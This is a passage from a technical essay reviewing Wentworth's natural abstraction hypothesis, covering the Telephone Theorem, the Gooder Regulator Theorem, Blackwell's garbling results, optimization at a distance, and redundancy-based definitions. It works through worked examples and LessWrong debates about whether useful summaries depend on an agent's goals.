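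They are right about the mathematics. If a line of players never makes a mistake, every layer is identical to the one before, fₙ(Mₙ) identifies the entire original message, and all the equations in the proof hold. The theorem rules out losing information at a steady rate forever, but it is consistent with both a world that preserves everything and one that preserves nothing.

Even for the gas, the theorem alone doesn't make the summary small. If molecules followed Newton's laws exactly, with no outside disturbance, the complete state of the gas tomorrow would determine its complete state today, so someone who knew tomorrow's state perfectly could run the collisions backwards and recover the position of every molecule at noon. The mutual information would never fall, and the summary would be as large as the full description of the gas. Wentworth gets a small summary by adding the physical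 fact that quantum uncertainty enters the motion of the molecules and the collisions quickly amplify it. The theorem then applies to whatever information survives.

He was careful about this in the AXRP interview, saying that "most information presumably is not arbitrarily perfectly conserved". In his reply to the review, he agreed that he had been overexcited and had made too strong a claim. He explained that intuitions from physics had for a while led him to treat deterministic constraints as if they implied a low-dimensional summary. In hindsight, he thought this was arguably not true in general.

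None of this shows that small summaries are rare. Chan, Lang and Jenner strongly agree that our universe has them at large distances, but they base this on intuition and examples, and advise readers not to treat the theorems as significant evidence for it. They also point out that the redundant information in some mathematical structures is clearly not small, so the claim must be about our universe in particular. Our universe contains both sorts of case, as the laser beam shows. A closed box of gas passes on a few numbers, while cables, which are common, and well-aimed beams pass on whatever their owners put into them.

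Even a complete record of the surviving information may be useless to an agent that can't decode it. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate this with a one-way permutation, a scrambling rule that is easy to apply but practically impossible to undo. If one layer scrambles the message this way, the mutual information doesn't fall, because each scrambled version corresponds to exactly one original, but nobody further along could read the message. The toaster's cooler air also encodes the original temperature, but decoding it takes only one addition. The theorem doesn't distinguish between these cases. Wentworth agreed with this objection as well, and said it was the main thing he had worked on over the past month.

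Even if the surviving information is small, easy to read and the same in every direction, the theorem does not divide it into separate variables. For a gear, the information might include its speed, temperature and mass, and nothing in the mathematics separates these from one another or from odd mixtures such as the speed multiplied by the square of the temperature. The review accordingly claims only that many different minds each learn *some part* of the same fairly small body of information. One engineer could follow only the gear's speed and another only its temperature, and both would fit that claim without sharing a variable.

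## 2021–2023: What all goals about one distant thing must know

The 2020 argument about goals concerned an agent that sets the state of a nearby system. Suppose instead that someone only observes the state x and then takes an action a. Their payoff u(a, Y) depends on the action and on a distant variable Y, which for now the action can't influence. What they can expect from each action is

E[u(a, Y) | x] = Σ u(a, y) · P(y | x),

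summed over the possible values y. The state x enters this formula only through P(Y | x), the *posterior*, which lists the probabilities that someone who has seen x should assign to the values of Y. As in the 2020 argument, this holds for any payoff function u, so an agent that forgets x and remembers only the posterior loses nothing, whatever it wants from Y.

Suppose X is the readings of a hundred rain gauges in the hills, and Y is whether the river will flood a town tomorrow. A baker with $500 worth of flour in her cellar can pay a porter $100 to carry it upstairs. She should pay if the chance of a flood is above 20 per cent. A jeweller with $10,000 worth of stock and the same porter should pay if the chance is above 1 per cent. If two different sets of readings both imply a 30 per cent chance of a flood, the baker should make the same decision in either case, and so should the jeweller,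 even if the rain fell in different valleys.

The statistician David Blackwell had proved a version of this in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). He considers an experiment whose results depend on which of N possible states of the world is the true one. For each result, he works out how probable each state would be if all N had started out equally likely. In any decision problem, someone who learns only those N probabilities can achieve the same expected losses as someone who saw the result itself.

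### The smallest summary that serves every such goal

The baker only needs to know whether the chance of a flood is above 20 per cent, which is a single bit rather than the whole posterior. For one goal, the posterior is an upper limit on what is worth remembering. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth gives conditions under which it is also a lower limit.

Wentworth was repairing a well-known result from Conant and Ashby's paper *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that controls an outcome, such as a thermostat. Wentworth thought the title badly misleading. Conant and Ashby prove that if a regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible, and uses no unnecessary randomness, its output is a fixed function of the system's state. But they assume that the regulator has direct access to this state, so a device that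 copied its input to its output could count as a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, add that researchers in artificial life have built many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model at all.

In Wentworth's version, the Gooder Regulator Theorem, information arrives in two stages. The agent first sees x and stores a message M(x). It then loses access to x and learns which game it has to play, meaning which payoff function applies. It has to choose its action from the message and the game alone. The theorem has four conditions:

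- The agent makes the best possible decisions.
- It has to carry information from the first stage to the second.
- Storage is costly, so the message contains as little information as possible.
- The set of possible games is rich enough. Whenever two states x and x′ lead to different posteriors over Y, at least one game has different best actions for them.

The proof then takes two steps. If x and x′ lead to the same posterior, the same actions are best in every game, so storing different messages for them would waste space. If they lead to different posteriors, some game requires different actions, so the messages have to differ. Therefore

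M(x) = M(x′) exactly when P(Y | x) = P(Y | x′).

Wentworth assumes there is only one best strategy, which keeps the proof short. If several strategies tie for best, one must also assume that the agent breaks the tie in whichever way saves storage.

The flood example illustrates a rich set of games. Suppose a warden reads the gauges tonight and must advise whichever shopkeeper calls tomorrow. For any two chances of a flood, such as 30 and 31 per cent, there could be a shopkeeper whose costs put the threshold between them. If any such shopkeeper might call, the warden needs to know the exact chance.

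*Convergent Preferences Over Information Structures*, a LessWrong post by the user paulom from 14 October 2023, gives a construction that works for any number of outcomes. For any two different posteriors p and q, the agent chooses between two actions. When Y takes its i-th value, the first action yields pᵢ/‖p‖ and the second yields qᵢ/‖q‖, where ‖p‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of p's entries. An agent with posterior p always does better with the first action, and one with posterior q always does better with the second. A rich enough set of games therefore always exists.

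The post also corrects a detail in Wentworth's conclusion that the stored message must be the posterior, up to a change of encoding. The warden could write "A" for a 30 per cent chance and "B" for a 60 per cent chance, and the letter alone wouldn't contain either number. If builders raised the river bank and the two chances fell to 10 and 40 per cent, he could keep using the same letters. Together, the letter and the warden's knowledge of how to act on it contain the posterior, and he can have that knowledge before he looks at any gauge.

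The theorem covers a single agent that doesn't yet know its task, or a record that many agents will share. It doesn't imply that the baker and the jeweller, each with one task known in advance, will remember the same thing. Step 4 of Wentworth's original reply, from "only this part of the system matters" to "everyone needs the same summary", therefore holds only in a limited form. One summary would serve every goal about Y, and no smaller summary would serve them all.

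### When actions change the outcome

An agent that can influence Y needs more. Its expected payoff from an action becomes

E[u(a, Y) | x, do(a)] = Σ u(a, y) · P(y | x, do(a)),

so it has to know the probabilities of Y for every action it could take.

Suppose two sets of gauge readings both imply a 30 per cent chance of a flood if nobody intervenes. In the first case, the water is coming down the main river, and opening a sluice would cut the chance to 5 per cent. In the second, it is coming down a stream that joins below the sluice, so opening the sluice would change nothing. A gambler who bets on floods can treat the two cases alike, but the engineer who operates the sluice can't. Both care about the same distant event, but they need different summaries of the readings because only the engineer can affect the flood.

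In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind prove a related result for agents that act over many steps. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see its current state and get from any state to any other. They show that if an agent is competent at enough goals with several stages, anyone who watches its choices can estimate P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′.

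The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. For example, it has to try action a in state s a hundred times and can commit either to landing in s′ at most 40 times or to landing there more than 40 times. A competent agent commits to whichever is more likely. By changing the number 40 and seeing where the agent switches, an experimenter can estimate the probability. If the agent can handle goals with up to n stages and fails at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent, the error is no larger than

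√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where P is the true probability. For a perfect agent and P = ½, this gives 0.1 for 51 stages and 0.01 for 5,001. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and can't see everything, and requires competence at fewer goals.

Richens and colleagues also prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. No procedure can extract a useful estimate of these probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is perfect. The stages in their theorem are subgoals, not layers in a causal graph, so this contrast doesn't establish that far-reaching goals are special. Their goals can also specify any state of the environment, however detailed. An agent that can pursue all of them needs to know how every state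 responds to every action, apart from transitions too rare to affect its success much. The theorem therefore supports the need for a model, but not specifically a small one, because the agent can't discard the low-level details.

### Goals about anything at all

The same thing happens when actions don't change the world. In paulom's basic setting, an agent sees the state of its environment, sends itself one of a limited number of messages, and acts on the message alone. A summary sorts the states into groups, with one message for each group. If goals can be about anything, every way of sorting is best for some goal. For example, a deck of cards can be sorted into red and black, or into one group with the queen of hearts, the four of clubs and all the diamonds, and another with the remaining cards. The second summary is best for someone who wins a dollar by naming which of its two groups a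 card is in.

Nevertheless, one summary can be at least as good as another for every possible goal. By Blackwell's theorem, this is true if and only if the second is a *garbling* of the first, meaning that someone who has the first could produce the second from it, perhaps with some added randomness, without looking at the world again. A thermometer that shows whole degrees is at least as good for every purpose as a light that comes on below freezing, because its owner can always work out whether the light would be on.

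One direction is easy, because anyone with the better summary can garble it and then do whatever the owner of the worse one would have done. For the other direction, suppose the second summary isn't a garbling of the first. Then it allows some pattern of actions across states that the first doesn't. The patterns available with the first form a convex set, a set without dents, so a flat surface can separate them from the new pattern. The orientation of that surface defines a payoff function for which the second summary is better. In 1951 Blackwell could prove this harder direction only for two possible states of the world. His later paper, *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), drops the assumption that an experiment has finitely many outcomes.

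A summary with more bits isn't necessarily better for everyone. An eight-bit barometer reading can be worthless to a person who needs the one bit from the freezing light. If two summaries sort states into the same number of groups but draw the boundaries differently, neither is a garbling of the other, so each is better for some goals. A theorem supports the critics on this point by showing that, without any restriction on goals, there is no summary that agents with equally small memories must all prefer.

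When goals are restricted to a distant system Y, two summaries are equally good for every goal if they give the same information about Y. The smallest summary that is best for all these goals is the one from the Gooder Regulator Theorem, which groups together states that give the same posterior over Y. But an agent needs enough memory to distinguish all the different posteriors. With less memory, as paulom points out, no single summary is best for every goal about Y. For example, if the warden can store only one bit about the flood, the baker wants that bit to record whether the chance of a flood is above 20 per cent, while the jeweller wants it to record whether the chance is above 1 per cent.

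### Two bits and room for one

A small example separates what distance determines from what goals determine. Let X consist of two independent fair bits, h and l. A distant variable Y equals h with probability 0.9, and l doesn't affect anything. Someone who wins a dollar for guessing Y correctly has a 90 per cent chance of winning if they remember only h and a 50 per cent chance if they remember only l. Remembering both is no better than remembering h alone.

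This is the argument from distance at its strongest. Some bettors will hope for a 1 and others for a 0, and their stakes may differ, but h is the only bit of X that any of them can use. A few can't use even h. For example, if a correct guess of 1 pays $20 and a correct guess of 0 pays $1, it is best to guess 1 whatever h was.

We can add a second distant variable, Z, which equals l with probability 0.9, independently of what happens to Y. The joint posterior over Y and Z differs across the four states of X, so a summary that serves every goal about the pair has to keep both bits. An agent that can keep only one bit has to choose which. The table gives its chance of winning each of three bets.

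| Agent remembers | Guess Y | Guess Z | Guess whether Y and Z match |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| l | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| whether h and l match | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| both bits | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

Each bet has a different best one-bit summary, and the three summaries share no information, since knowing h doesn't help predict l or whether the two match. All three goals are far-reaching, and both bits are transmitted equally well.

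If X had a million more bits that faded before reaching Y or Z, nobody betting on Y or Z would want them. Distance therefore limits which information is useful, and an agent's goals determine which of that information it needs. How much the goals matter depends on how much information reaches distant places compared with how much the agent can remember. For a sealed tank of gas, only three numbers do, and any agent that can do physics can remember all three. For a city, a great many facts reliably do, such as who owes money to whom and which bridges are closed, and nobody remembers them all.

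Engineers who design prediction systems use the goal to decide what information to keep. *Ideal Abstractions for Decision-Focused Learning* (2023) notes that a system may predict every pixel of an image when the decision it supports needs only regions, and proposes using the decision's payoffs to find the right simplification. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise holds that a model needs only the properties relevant to its purpose. Neither paper settles how much the summaries for different purposes would overlap.

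paulom reports Wentworth's answer to the problem of limited memory. A person can understand that the trees of one species share most of their DNA, and use that fact in reasoning, without knowing the sequence. In the same way, a bettor on Y could have the concept of l without remembering its value, and look it up if the stakes changed. Agents could then share a set of concepts while storing different facts. This is plausible for DNA, because an agent can examine another tree later, but it doesn't help the agent in the two-bit example, which has to decide what to keep before the bits disappear. paulom also doubts that it covers concepts so complicated that an agent can't store even a pointer to them.

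### Bigger memories, unrelated summaries

The amount of memory can also change *which* information is worth keeping. paulom constructs cases where, even for a single fixed goal, an agent with more memory does best to discard some of the information it would keep with less.

In one of them, the state has two independent parts, one with three possible values and the other with four. Acting correctly on the first part earns 4 and acting correctly on the second earns 5, but the agent can act on only one. If its summary of the state can be one of only three messages, it can track the first part perfectly and earn 4 every time. Tracking the second part instead would make it right three-quarters of the time and earn it 3.75 on average. With four possible messages, it can track the second part perfectly and earn 5. It should then drop the first part, so its best three-message and four-message summaries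 share no information.

The same thing can happen to many agents with different goals at once. Imagine a machine that dispenses ten different prizes. Each player chooses a prize and gets one pull of a lever. The left lever works if the player correctly names the season, but it jams one time in a hundred. The right lever works if the player correctly names the weekday, Monday to Friday, and it never jams. If a player's memory can hold any one of four messages, the player should remember the season and win 99 per cent of the time, because distinguishing only four of the five weekdays would win 80 per cent. If it can hold any one of five, the player should remember the weekday. Players with the same size of memory should therefore remember the same thing, whichever prize they want, but players with these two different sizes should remember unrelated things.

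This example is more favourable to the natural abstraction hypothesis than the one with two bits, because all the players reach their different prizes through the same two levers, so their goals don't affect the summary at all. But it also shows that agreement among agents of one size needn't extend to more capable ones, which matters if the smaller agents are people.

In a variant, the machine also displays one of ten numbers, each matching one prize, and the right lever works only if the player names the season and asks for the prize that matches the number. With room for four messages, everyone should still remember the season. With room for a fifth, they disagree, because each player wants to use it for the occasions when their favourite prize comes up. But even unlimited memory would raise a player's chance of winning the one prize they want from 99 to only 99.1 per cent. If using more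 memory carries a significant penalty, they will all stop at four messages and agree. paulom thinks natural abstractions would need this pattern, with strong agreement on a coarse summary and small gains beyond it, to be useful in practice. paulom acknowledges building the pattern into this environment, and the mathematics does not show that real environments have it.

In general, paulom can prove only the weaker claim that some summaries serve more goals than others. This is closely related to Turner's results on power. Choosing a summary is like moving to a state from which the agent will later act, and a summary that makes more outcomes attainable is like a state with more options. Suppose the outcomes attainable with one summary include, after relabelling, all those attainable with another. Then the first summary does at least as well on average, provided the relabelling doesn't make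 any goal more or less likely.

The two-bit example shows why that proviso matters. If h reaches nine distant variables, l reaches one, and each agent bets on a variable picked at random, then nine agents in ten will keep h. paulom's model has no notion of distance, but the post suggests adding the argument from distance in this way, by claiming that most goals concern far-away things because most things are far away. That claim depends on how one counts goals. If every agent bets on the variable that l reaches, they will all keep l, however many other variables h reaches.

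## 2022: Scouts' reports, and agents that care only about what is near

People were arguing about how to count goals well before paulom's post. In *No Abstraction Without a Goal*, published on LessWrong on January 10, 2022, dkirmani argues that every summary depends on a goal. He gives the example of a military scout who tells his general how many bombers are in the enemy's hangar but doesn't mention the bluejays he saw.

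dkirmani also anticipated Wentworth's definition, on which a good summary preserves whatever helps to predict distant things. dkirmani's answer is that making rough models of distant things is itself a purpose, and one that natural selection favours. A gazelle that takes no notice of lions until they arrive is unlikely to leave many descendants. This answer moves the goal back a step without removing it. It also concedes a good deal to Wentworth, because if selection gives most organisms this purpose, they should end up with similar summaries of what is far away.

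### How much a bomber count gives away

One commenter replied that the bombers would be worth reporting even to somebody with no interest in the war, because their number helps predict who will control the land and how much damage there will be, while bluejays barely affect the area. The reply was that anyone who brings up the ownership of land and the state of buildings has already revealed something about their values. The commenter then explained that these two facts matter widely because landowners decide what happens on their land, people whose buildings survive tend to stay, and the people who live in a place influence it the most.

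The commenter admitted they weren't an ornithologist. Blue jays bury acorns and don't come back for all of them, so over centuries they help determine where oaks grow. Still, a count from one morning would be poor evidence about a future forest.

A rough calculation shows that both the reply and the rejoinder can be right. Suppose the general might have any of 100 goals, all equally likely. With 90 of them he would want to know about bombers, and with one he would want to know about bluejays. Someone who hears him ask about bombers can rule out ten goals, and so gains log₂(100/90), or about 0.15 bits, of information about what he wants. Someone who hears him ask about bluejays can rule out 99 goals, and so gains about 6.6 bits. Both questions leak information about his values, but the one about bluejays leaks more than forty times as much.

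A defender of the essay argues roughly that the concept of a tree helps with many goals, such as climbing out of reach of a charging rhino, but not with every possible goal, so using it gives some evidence of what a person wants. That evidence is weak if the concept helps with nearly everyone's goals, and on this view the natural abstraction hypothesis needs only that to be true.

Numbers like 90 and 1 are hard to justify. The reply about land argues that bombers influence more distant variables, but that depends on which variables are counted. If every bird's nest in the county fifty years from now counted as one, the bluejays might influence more. Ownership also has far-reaching effects only because farmers, courts and armies act on it. Goals therefore do help determine which facts matter far away, but they are the goals of everyone in the area. An observer with quite different goals, such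 as a visitor who came only for the bluejays, would still have to take them into account and find out who owned the wood.

Other commenters suspected that the essay's title was true by definition. The defender answered that a scout who comes back with a poem about nature probably has different goals from the general's. But if one can always find a suitable goal afterwards, the title's claim rules nothing out. The previous section gave a mathematical version of this problem, in which every way of sorting states into groups is best for some goal. Another commenter pointed out that wildlife can matter in a war, since soldiers may have to hunt if the enemy attacks their supply train. The defender admitted to having spoken too strongly, but was willing to bet that a list of wildlife is less relevant to winning than the number of bombers. That is a bet about causes and effects, so by this point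 the two sides were using the same kind of evidence.

In the same comments, one commenter remarked that more physical processes preserve high-order bits than low-order ones, which comes closer to a purely physical argument. The commenter's examples were photography and dyeing two pieces of cloth in one vat. The commenter granted that an agent could care about only the low-order bits, but thought it would be "a really weird agent".

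Photography and dyeing are gentle processes, but a later essay, *Maybe Insensitive Functions are a Natural Ontology Generator?*, returns to the gas of billiard balls, where predictions depend on ever lower digits of the starting conditions as time passes. The high-order digits of a ball's position soon become as useless as the rest, and only conserved quantities such as the total energy still help. So some information does survive better for physical reasons, but being high-order is only a rough sign that information will survive.

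### What counts as an action

In May of the same year, Wentworth's *Optimization at a Distance* (2022) extended the argument from what an agent knows to what it does. The usual way to model an agent is to draw a boundary around it in a causal graph, treating arrows going in as observations and arrows going out as actions. Wentworth sees three problems with this. First, a person's hair bumping into air molecules would count as an action, though nobody thinks of it as one. Second, it is unclear where the boundary belongs, since drivers often identify with the whole car. Third, one can draw a boundary around a rock, call whatever it does its "actions", and claim that the rock wants to do exactly those things.

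Wentworth's solution is to count something as an agent only if it steers things many layers away. A person planning a party acts now to influence a later event, and the layers in between might be the states of the world at each moment until then. He argues from the Telephone Theorem that only a fairly small summary of what the person does now reaches the party. He defines the person's actions as the contents of that summary, and their observations as the contents of the summary that comes back.

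This deals with the hair, because collisions with air molecules affect distant things only through a few quantities such as temperature and pressure. It also makes the boundary less important, because the summary fifty miles down the road is the same whether one draws the boundary around the driver or the car. As for the rock, one commenter observed that a messy room sometimes becomes tidier after a person enters it, but stays about the same if someone puts a rock in the corner. Wentworth agreed that this was the intuition he had in mind.

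The definition has the same weaknesses as the theorem. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the summary is small, and a party is a finite distance away. In a comment on a follow-up, *Distributed Decisions* (2022), Wentworth acknowledged that he didn't yet have a precise idea of the distance or time over which a summary has to last.

Lasting effects also aren't enough to make something an agent. Leon Lang asked whether a laser that sends the text of the Bible into empty space is optimising anything, and tentatively thought it was. By that standard, anything that leaves a durable trace is optimising. Another commenter, aysja, imagined a human who presses buttons according to the internal state of a rock, so that the rock affects distant things after all. Wentworth replied that he was setting out only some of the necessary conditions, and that he hadn't covered robustness, which means that an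 agent still reaches its target when its surroundings change.

Wentworth pictures an agent as a *phased array*, a field of small antennas whose timing engineers adjust until the waves reinforce one another in a chosen direction. If 100 equal antennas are in step, the combined wave is 100 times as high as a single antenna's and, because power depends on the square of the height, 10,000 times as powerful. If the timing is random, the power averages only 100 times that of one antenna. A distant receiver picks up only the sum of the waves, and many different antenna settings produce the same sum. The host's invitations, phone calls and shopping trips combine similarly to produce a party. One commenter complained that influence only flows outward in this picture, while real agents act, see what happens and act again. Wentworth agreed, and suggested an array that receives as well as transmits.

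### Turning distant goals into present ones

Adam Shimi had suggested to Wentworth a couple of years earlier that optimising things far away might be important. Wentworth had objected at the time that any goal about distant things is equivalent to some goal about present actions. If u(X) is the value of a distant outcome X and A is what the agent does now, define

u′(A) = E[u(X) | do(A)].

Under the new goal u′, each present action is worth the average value of its distant results. Calculating these values backwards from the end is called dynamic programming. Say the host values a good party at 10 points and a bad one at 0. If phoning the caterer now gives an 80 per cent chance of a good party and watching television gives 30 per cent, then phoning is worth 8 points and television 3. Someone with no thought of a party, who enjoyed phoning caterers at 8 points and watching television at 3,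 would behave identically. If every distant goal has an equivalent local goal like this, it seems pointless to define agents by their distant goals.

Wentworth answers in the essay that the equivalence needn't hold in the other direction. Suppose a person can set ten switches up or down, and the only information that reaches a distant target is how many are up. The switches have 1,024 possible settings, but only 11 possible totals. Any goal about the target must give the same value to all 252 settings with five switches up. Someone who wants the switches to alternate up and down, starting with up, prefers one of those settings to the other 251, and no goal about the target can produce that preference.

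Shimi recalled an intuition that there are more ways to optimise what is near than what is far, and counting the goals in this example confirms it. If a goal is a set of acceptable results, there are 2¹¹ (2,048) goals about the total and 2¹⁰²⁴, a 309-digit number, about the switches.

An observer couldn't tell which kind of goal the person had just by looking at the switches, because the alternating pattern also has five switches up. The observer would have to offer the person a different setting with five up and see whether they minded.

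The example also relies on the other details being completely lost. If they only fade, the conversion can work in both directions, provided the distant stakes are high enough. In the line of players who each get a single bit wrong one time in a hundred, a person who would gain about $600 million if the thousandth player heard a 1 should pay $1 to have the line start with a 1, and so should a person who cares only about the first bit and values a 1 there at $1. Ruling out the first person as unrealistic requires an assumption about how much agents want things.

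Wentworth noted that he had only dismissed one counterargument, and hadn't yet shown that some systems optimise at a distance while others don't.

### Agents that stay in their corner

In the comments, Martín Soto asked about an agent that cares only about a few variables very close to it. He offered Wentworth a possible answer, that nearby variables depend on the rest of the world, so the agent will almost always have to optimise some distant things to protect the near ones.

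This has some merit, since someone whose only wish is to keep one vase intact for fifty years has reasons to care about burglars, fire regulations and the price of insurance. *On Goal-Models* suggests that most people may be in a similar position. It proposes that people choose their goals and plans to maintain an image of themselves, such as being a good person or a successful one. This image is local because it is about the person rather than the wider world. Somebody who needs to think of herself as a good doctor may spend forty years curing other people. But the essay points out that she could also protect the image by avoiding evidence against it, which requires much less knowledge of the world.

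Wentworth rejected Soto's answer. He wrote that if an agent doesn't care about anything far away, even as a means to something else, "I probably just don't care about that agent". He said it would stay in its tiny corner of the universe and mostly not be relevant to him.

This makes the argument narrower. In 2020 Wentworth had set aside goals about the low-level details of a particular system, but an agent with such goals could still use summaries of everything else. Now he sets aside a whole class of agents because of what they want, leaving a claim only about agents that care about distant things. Someone studying which AI systems might affect humanity has good reason to concentrate on those. But a believer in goal-relativity can accept the narrower claim in full, since it doesn't cover how mice, thermostats or players of the pixel-flipping game divide up what is near them.

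Wentworth's reason also doesn't cover every agent he excludes, because an agent can have distant effects without caring about them. A man who wants only a weed-free pond may use so much poison that he kills the fish in the river downstream. The people who live there have to understand him, but the argument from distance gives no reason to expect that he has any concept of the river.

Bacteria seem harder to dismiss as a counterexample. They follow chemical gradients, which seemed agent-like to aysja, but the chemicals they seek are right next to them. Wentworth answered that most agent-like things that last, including humans and bacteria, optimise their own *future* state, which is far from the present decision. *E. coli*, for example, swims in a straight line for about a second and then tumbles into a new direction, and it tumbles less often when the concentration of food is rising. An enormous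 number of molecular collisions occur between one tumble and the next meal.

This answer might mean that a rock counts as an agent after all. Another commenter, ryan_b, remembered a story about a lecture in which John von Neumann treated evolution as a universal principle. If success means passing one's information on into the future, atoms are extremely successful, and a rock also does well because it remains a rock. Robustness, the condition that Wentworth left for later, separates the rock from a bacterium. If somebody moves the sugar, the bacterium changes course, while a rock behaves the same wherever it is.

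If a second counts as far away, hardly any goal is local, so the argument covers nearly every agent. But it is then less informative, because a lot of information can survive for a second. In still water, a blob of sugar a tenth of a millimetre across blurs in about ten seconds, and one a centimetre across takes most of a day. The time increases with the square of the width, so blobs of intermediate sizes fade at every rate in between, and there is no plateau of the kind that the finite version of the argument needs. A bacterium needs to know about the small blob, a snail might use the large one, and a person deciding whether to stock the pond with trout next spring needs to know about neither. All three have goals that are many collisions away, but they should summarise the same water differently.

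### The position of the door handle

Even an agent with a distant goal has to start from where it is. Suppose a woman in London wants to be at her sister's wedding in Edinburgh tomorrow. To leave her flat, she first has to get her hand to the door handle, accurate to within a couple of centimetres, but nobody at the wedding could work out whether the handle was 100 or 105 centimetres from the floor.

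Let X be the height of the handle, A the height at which she reaches for it, and Y whether she gets to the wedding. If she always finds the handle, then

P(Y | X = 100) = P(Y | X = 105),

so a summary that keeps only what X reveals about Y will leave out the height. But to act, she needs the probabilities for each thing she could do, like the engineer with the sluice, and these are different:

P(Y | X = 100, do(A = 100)) > P(Y | X = 105, do(A = 100)).

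If the handle could be anywhere along a metre of door and she has to locate it to within a four-centimetre band, she needs to distinguish 25 positions. That takes about 4.6 bits of information, none of which will reach Edinburgh.

An extreme case of this solves a puzzle of Wentworth's, who asked how much extra control over a target an agent could gain by observing a single bit. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* (dr s, 2023) answers that there is no limit. In its example, the first part of the agent's action has to match a secret key. If it does, the rest of the action is copied onto the target, however long it is. An agent that knows a one-bit key can write a million bits exactly as it likes, while one that has to guess the key succeeds only half the time. The message on the target contains no trace of the key.

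Wentworth's own picture of the phased array raises the same difficulty. The distant receiver picks up only the sum, but to make the sum large, somebody has to get the timing of every antenna right. Dish antennas require similar care. Usoff, Clarke and colleagues (2014), in *Optimizing the HUSIR Antenna Surface*, describe work on a radar for imaging satellites. They explain that a dish's gain, which measures how strongly it concentrates waves in one direction, falls exponentially as the errors in its surface grow. By the standard formula, the fraction of the gain that remains is

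exp(−(4πε/λ)²),

where ε is the typical size of the errors and λ is the wavelength. With waves 3 millimetres long, errors of 0.06 millimetres cost about 6 per cent of the gain, and errors of 0.3 millimetres cost about 79 per cent. So to get a strong beam to a satellite hundreds of kilometres away, engineers need to know the shape of the dish to a small fraction of a millimetre.

The most promising answer to this difficulty is that the details can stay local. In *Distributed Decisions*, Wentworth describes a company whose employees share a goal but mostly use information that nobody else has. Each of them sees some local facts o and chooses an action a to maximise

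E[u(X) | o, do(a)],

where u is the same for everyone. A cashier in upstate New York doesn't need to know the details of station 13 on the assembly line in Shenzhen. If the station starts to spend another 10 cents on each item, though, the cashier has to charge about 10 cents more. If the assembly line shuts down for a day and turns out 10,000 fewer items, the company's shops have to sell 10,000 fewer. A few totals of money and stock are nearly all that the two places need to exchange. Wentworth calls these resources, as he did in his StarCraft example.

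The woman's journey could work the same way. She needs to know the height of the handle for about a second and can then forget it, while her plans for the rest of the day depend only on whether she left on time. This is a good account of what the separate stages of a long plan need to have in common, but the local knowledge can still be extensive and important. Most of what the company's employees know concerns their own tills and machines, and the argument from distance gives no reason to expect another company to divide them up the same way.

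Different goals may still require the same local knowledge if they require the same means. Someone leaving a flat for a wedding and someone leaving it for the dentist both have to find the door handle. A mouse leaving the same flat needs to know the height of the gap under the door instead, because of its body rather than its destination. But even among people, the goal can make a difference. A burglar also has to find the handle, but he needs to know which floorboards creak as well, so that he can avoid being heard.

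## 2022–2025: Defining redundancy without mentioning a goal

Whoever applies the Telephone Theorem has to choose a chain of layers, and that choice can depend on a goal. Wentworth's next two definitions don't need a chain. Both depend only on how many parts of a system share a piece of information, so they can be applied without specifying what the information is for.

*Abstractions as Redundant Information* (2022) starts with the example of pencils. A person who doesn't know that pencils usually have a graphite core inside wood could learn it from any of a huge number of pencils, and a person who does know it can predict what is inside all the others. Similarly, an observer can estimate a gear's rotation speed from any small patch of the metal and then predict the motion of every other patch.

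Wentworth turns this into mathematics with a procedure called *resampling*. It starts from a list of variables, their actual values and a joint probability distribution. Pick one variable at random, forget its value, and draw a new value from its probabilities given all the others. Then repeat this many times. The redundant information is whatever the final values still reveal about the original ones:

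redundant information = I(X⁰; X^∞),

where X⁰ is the original set of values and X^∞ is the set after very many redraws.

Suppose the variables are the genomes of many people. If someone forgets one genome and redraws it, the new one will match the rest wherever they all agree. Where 10 per cent of the others have a mutation, the new genome will have about a 10 per cent chance of having it. What humans have in common therefore survives, but one person's particular combination of mutations is lost at the first redraw.

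A smaller example has two variables, a coin toss and a written record of it. If the record is always right, anyone who forgets one can restore it from the other, so the bit survives for ever. If the record is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each restoration can introduce a mistake at that rate, and the bit is gradually lost, like a message in the game of Telephone.

Wentworth's third example is a stick that someone has measured n times, with a typical error of σ each time. Redrawing the length given the measurements moves it by about σ/√n, and redrawing the measurements given the length moves their average by about the same amount. After T rounds, the length has typically drifted by

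σ√(2T/n).

With errors of a millimetre and 50 rounds, this is one millimetre for 100 measurements and a hundredth of a millimetre for a million.

The result therefore depends on the number of redraws. If a system is finite and every combination of values is possible, all information about the starting values eventually disappears. Statisticians rely on this when they use the same procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to explore a distribution from an arbitrary starting point. Wentworth avoids the problem by imagining infinitely many variables, and he hopes a mathematician will make the limits rigorous. In a real system, one has to choose how many redraws to make, as one has to choose a distance when using the Telephone Theorem.

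### One summary for every direction

Wentworth sketches a proof that all information that travels far survives resampling. By the Telephone Theorem, an observer can compute such information from each layer separately. Resampling a variable in one layer therefore doesn't destroy the information, because the other layers still contain it. Since this is true whichever way the layers run, the information that survives resampling provides a single summary, F, that makes far-apart variables independent in every direction.

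This is why Wentworth doesn't need to specify a direction in Filan's example of the house with two antennas. Every layer of air along each beam carries the signal, so the signal in one layer can be recovered from the neighbouring layers, and F includes both *The Simpsons* and the heart rates. An agent who cares about only one distant receiver will find what it needs in F, along with the signals that go elsewhere. F is the same for every agent because it covers all directions, so it may be much larger than any one agent needs. One commenter pointed out that Wentworth assumes F without showing that a small one exists in any realistic setting.

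The same commenter worried about where the probabilities come from. If the universe contains no real randomness, the distribution used for the redraws must represent some observer's beliefs, and observers with different beliefs could get different redundant information. Wentworth and David Lorell handle this in their later definition by starting with two observers who make the same predictions and asking how much their concepts could still differ.

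### Natural latents

A *latent variable* is one that a model uses to explain observations without being one of them, such as the unknown bias of a die. Wentworth and Lorell divide the observations into parts, X₁ and X₂ in the simplest case. A latent Λ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

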